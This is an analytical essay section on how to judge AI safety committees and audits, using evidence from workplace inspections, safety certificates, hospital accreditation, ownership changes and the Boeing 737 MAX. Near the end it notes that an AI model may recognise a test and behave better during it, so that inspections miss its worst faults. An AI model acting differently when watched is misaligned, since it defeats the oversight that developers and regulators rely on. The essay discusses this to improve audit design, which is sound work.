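| Cases where the body overruled management | Managers comply, and the decision lasts | Managers, staff or investors reverse it, as in 2023 |
| Trustees' requests for information | The answer leads to new advice or a different vote | The company withholds it, or nobody asks |

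The auditor should examine every major release and policy change over a period, including those that went ahead without trouble. If a committee considered 20 releases and delayed two, tracing the delays could show that the committee had power, but the auditor would need to examine the other 18 to learn whether it let something dangerous through.

Written records can miss proposals that managers dropped because they expected the committee to refuse, so the auditor would have to ask managers about them. The auditor could interview each manager separately and check the answers against earlier drafts and schedules. People tend to remember themselves as cautious, particularly after an accident, so a dated draft deserves more weight than a recollection.

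Much of this material is commercially sensitive, but Kolter's committee could publish the most useful figures without naming a model or describing a weakness: how many releases it reviewed each year, how many it delayed and how often it overruled management.

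## What other industries show about inspection, ownership and accidents

Figures from Kolter's committee could show how often it changed a decision, but not whether fewer accidents followed. Researchers have measured how inspections, certificates and changes of owner affect accidents in other industries, where injuries or deaths can be counted across thousands of workplaces.

### Random inspections of workplaces

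Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 single-site firms picked this way with 409 similar ones. The firms had 34 employees on average. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

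In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers did not rely on firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find that a firm has not recorded all its injuries and order it to keep better records, so the logged injury rate can rise even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change a firm's incentives to record those. Bizet (2017) found a similar problem at French nuclear plants, where local monitoring led managers to follow reporting rules more closely but did not affect how much care they took over safety.

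The California researchers found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the estimate for sales was imprecise, and the data were compatible with a fall of up to 8.4%.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. Cal/OSHA drew firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they chose similar firms for comparison themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as "moderate" in a review. The Department also noted that inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so the comparison group might include firms that Cal/OSHA had selected but never inspected.

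A later study examined a federal programme that did use a full lottery to select workplaces for inspection. OSHA ran the programme for workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, and the study included 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being selected reduced serious injuries, those that kept someone off work, by 3% over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so the effect of an actual inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. OSHA also inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

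*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for what appears to be the same programme. Each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Some of the difference probably comes from the longer period and from how the paper trethe workplaces that OSHA inspected late. Both estimates imply about five serious injuries per workplace per year. At that rate, the whole sample would have had roughly 250,000 serious injuries in four years, and even with that many, a 3% effect was hard to distinguish from chance.

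### Certificates that organisations seek

OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary international standard for managing safety at work, on which the newer ISO 45001 is based. To be certified, a company had to adopt certain procedures, but it did not have to reach a particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with a government survey of injuries from 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 American certifications, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. The research focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, itself a certifier.

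The researchers matched these workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes in their injury records. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. They also found safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional injury was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting a certified system in the next two years.

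Matching can correct for a good past record, but not for a recent decision to improve. A new, safety-minded factory manager might apply for the certificate and install better machine guards in the same year. The study's estimate of the certificate's effect would then include some of the guards' benefit.

Levine described a worse version of this problem in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which accept only firms with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' records will then show that injuries fell after they adopted the methods. A safety seal that required AI developers to go a year without serious incidents would make its members look safer in the same way, whether or not its methods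 worked.

Hospital accreditation looks less effective. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 4.2 million patients at 4,400 hospitals. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 hospitals, and state inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063. Crist, writing for Reuters Health, reports that death rates did not differ between the two groups and that accredited hospitals had only slightly fewer readmissions.

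Ashish Jha, a co-author, said that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to be accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accrediting body (Advisory Board, 2018). This should have made accreditation look better than it is, so the lack of a difference in deaths is striking. However, wealthy hospitals may also treat sicker patients, and a study of records may not fully correct for that. The study also compares private accreditation with government review, so inspectors had examined the hospitals in both groups, and the result cannot show that inspection is useless.

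Pellegrini (2019) objected in a column for surgeons that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. Of 170 published analyses he cited, 135 (79%) favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. That count gives a small, weak study the same weight as one of 4,400 hospitals, and researchers may be less likely to publish a result that shows no effect. His point about outcomes is reasonable, but it could make the test too easy, because an accreditor that requires better paperwork will probably get it whether or not more patients survive.

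### Owners with stronger profit incentives

After several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in various safety measures at the sold reactors with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales.

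She was more cautious in a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, writing that safety had not worsened and might have improved. Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding incidents. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $29 million in revenue if an incident shuts it down for 30 days. The sales changed both the owner and the price rules, so the study cannot separate their effects. Better scores on safety measures also don't prove that a meltdown became less likely.

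Profit had the opposite effect in nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. These firms typically borrow heavily to buy a company and try to sell it at a profit within three to seven years. The researchers followed 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, about one in six of whom died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

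A simple comparison of changes at these homes with changes at other for-profit homes found an increase in deaths of only 2%. But the homes admitted healthier patients after the buyouts, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby. Among patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived farther away. The two groups were otherwise very similar.

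This works much like a lottery in which living near a private equity home raises a patient's chance of going to one by 20 percentage points. If private equity ownership adds two points to a patient's risk of death, the nearby group's death rate should be higher by a fifth of that, or 0.4 points. By the standard formula, detecting a gap that small takes about 140,000 patients in each group. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this method and estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about two points, or 11% of the average risk. They calculated that this implied about 22,500 additional deaths over 12 years. Gupta and colleagues (2024) reported the same 11% in the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*.

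The buyouts cut the hours of nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, by 3% per patient-day. But the homes employed more registered nurses, so a rating based only on the best-qualified staff would have improved. The method assumes that distance affects a patient's survival only through the choice of home, and nobody can fully test that assumption. The buyers also chose which homes to buy, so the 11% may not apply to homes they didn't buy.

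Both changes strengthened the incentive to make a profit. The results may differ because poor safety is more likely to reduce a reactor owner's revenue than a nursing home's. A reactor's owner loses revenue when an incident stops production. Nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from government programmes, which pay a fixed amount per day regardless of quality, and families find quality hard to judge.

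AI developers probably fall somewhere between the two. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files will lose business, but most victims of a pathogen made with a model's help would never have been customers. Profit may therefore encourage a developer to prevent everyday failures but give it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

Neither study tested a guardian body, and the nursing home study excluded nonprofit homes. The studies show that a change of control can improve or worsen safety, but they don't show that a trust or foundation would improve it.

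### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually delegated more of its certification work to manufacturers, until Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled technical experts. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

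The case shows that a certification system can look thorough on paper and still fail if the certifiers depend on the company they check, because employees feel pressure, stay quiet or lose the argument. AI auditors can look for these problems with confidential surveys of a developer's safety staff.

One case cannot show how much delegation increases the risk of a crash. The FAA also delegated certification during years when commercial aviation had an exceptionally good safety record, and a full government check might have missed the same faults. The 96% figure counts all parts equally, so the remaining 4% could include many of the most dangerous ones. The survey figures also have no comparison, so a researcher would need the same survey from a manufacturer whose certifiers worked for someone else to judge whether 39% is high.

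### Why the results differ

| Change | Who decided where it happened | Comparison group | Harm measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California inspection | A lottery | Similar firms chosen by the researchers | Injury claims | 9.4% fewer |
| Federal inspection | A lottery | Workplaces not drawn | Injuries that kept someone off work | 4% to 9% fewer |
| OHSAS 18001 certificate | The company | Similar workplaces without one | Injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer |
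| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | Hospitals under state review | Deaths | No meaningful difference |
| Sale of nuclear reactors | Utilities and buyers | Reactors not sold | Various safety measures | Improved, or no worse |
| Private equity buyout | Investors | Other for-profit homes | Deaths within 90 days of a stay | 11% more |

The largest reduction comes from the certificate, which companies chose to seek, and the smallest from the federal lottery. We would expect this if companies that volunteer are already improving. But the treatments also differ, since a certified company has to follow the procedures all year, while an inspector only visits. The true effect of a certificate could therefore be larger than that of an inspection, and we cannot tell from these studies how much of the 20% is due to selection.

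Penalties might explain why inspections work, since a firm that ignores an inspector is breaking the law, while one that fails a certifier's audit only goes without a certificate. Gujarat's dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most. But penalties cannot be the whole explanation if OHSAS certificates reduce injuries. Companies that want to improve may benefit from a good procedure even without the threat of a penalty.

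The choice of outcome also affects how easily researchers can find a benefit. Most injuries at work are accidents that an employer might have prevented, whereas most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. Suppose 10% of patients die and errors cause one in 20 of those deaths. An accreditor who prevented a fifth of those errors would lower the death rate from 10% to 9.9%, which even a large study could miss. Researchers could have the same difficulty with AI if they judged audits by counting all cyberattacks instead of only those that a developer's safeguards could have stopped.

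### Whether the results apply to AI developers

There are too few frontier AI developers for a comparison like the ones above. The California study covered 818 firms, while a study of frontier developers would cover about five. OSHA could also afford thousands of inspections because a federal inspection cost only about $3,400, whereas METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits alone.

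Near misses may be frequent enough to study, but small effects would still be hard to detect. Suppose an unaudited developer loses control of its agents 80 times a year and audits reduce this by 9.4%, the reduction found in California. By the formula used earlier for catastrophes, detecting this reduction would take about 21 company-years in each group, compared with 0.6 if audits halved the incidents. Detecting a 3% reduction would take about 215. For catastrophes with a 1% yearly risk, detecting a 9.4% reduction would take about 170,000 company-years in each group.

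Rapid changes in AI would probably shorten the benefit of an audit. A guard on a factory saw will still work in five years, but a developer may replace an audited model within months. If an audit reduced incidents by 9.4% for six months instead of five years, it would prevent only a tenth as many. Faults in management may last longer than a model, so a fix to the way a company checks its test environments, for instance, could protect many generations of models.

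Workplace inspectors can check a site against detailed rules. Levine argues that his results also suggest the rules themselves are useful, because enforcing useless ones would have raised costs without preventing injuries. AI auditors have far fewer agreed standards to check against. Brundage and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, which has more than a century of research behind it. An AI auditor might enforce today's best practice perfectly and still achieve little if that practice does not prevent catastrophes.

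Enforcement is also weaker. Developers commission most AI audits themselves, and no regulator fines them for a bad result. These audits resemble OHSAS certification more than Cal/OSHA inspections. The European Commission's enforcement powers and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring AI closer to the conditions under which inspections worked.

The best reason to learn from these industries is that many AI incidents have begun with ordinary organisational failures. A misconfiguration connected Anthropic's evaluations to the internet, much as a factory might leave a guard off a machine. Employees who are afraid of their managers will keep quiet, whether they build airliners or train models. Inspections have reduced accidents of this kind without detectable harm to business. Equally good evidence about AI catastrophes would take thousands of years to collect, so developers cannot wait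 for it.

But the studies of inspections and certificates all measured frequent harms, each affecting one or a few people. Texas City's refinery had its best injury record the year before it exploded, so 9% fewer injuries does not imply 9% fewer disasters. Unlike factory machinery, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, so an inspection regime that works well for machinery could miss the most dangerous AI faults.

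This objection is strong enough that neither the 9.4% nor the 20% should be applied to AI. It matters less for audits of how a company runs its tests and handles warnings, because those depend on people, and inspectors have long experience of checking what people do. Studies of AI audits could also mislead in the same ways as these studies. For example, a developer that tightens its audits after a terrible year will probably have fewer incidents the next year even if the audits do nothing, just as injuries at a workplace usually decline after a sudden spike.

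Levine told Congress that 40 years after OSHA's founding, there was little rigorous evidence on its effects, and urged lawmakers to build evaluation into more programmes. A state that assigned AI audits by lottery could evaluate them cheaply. It would only need to keep a list of every system in the draw to give researchers the comparison group that California's study lacked.
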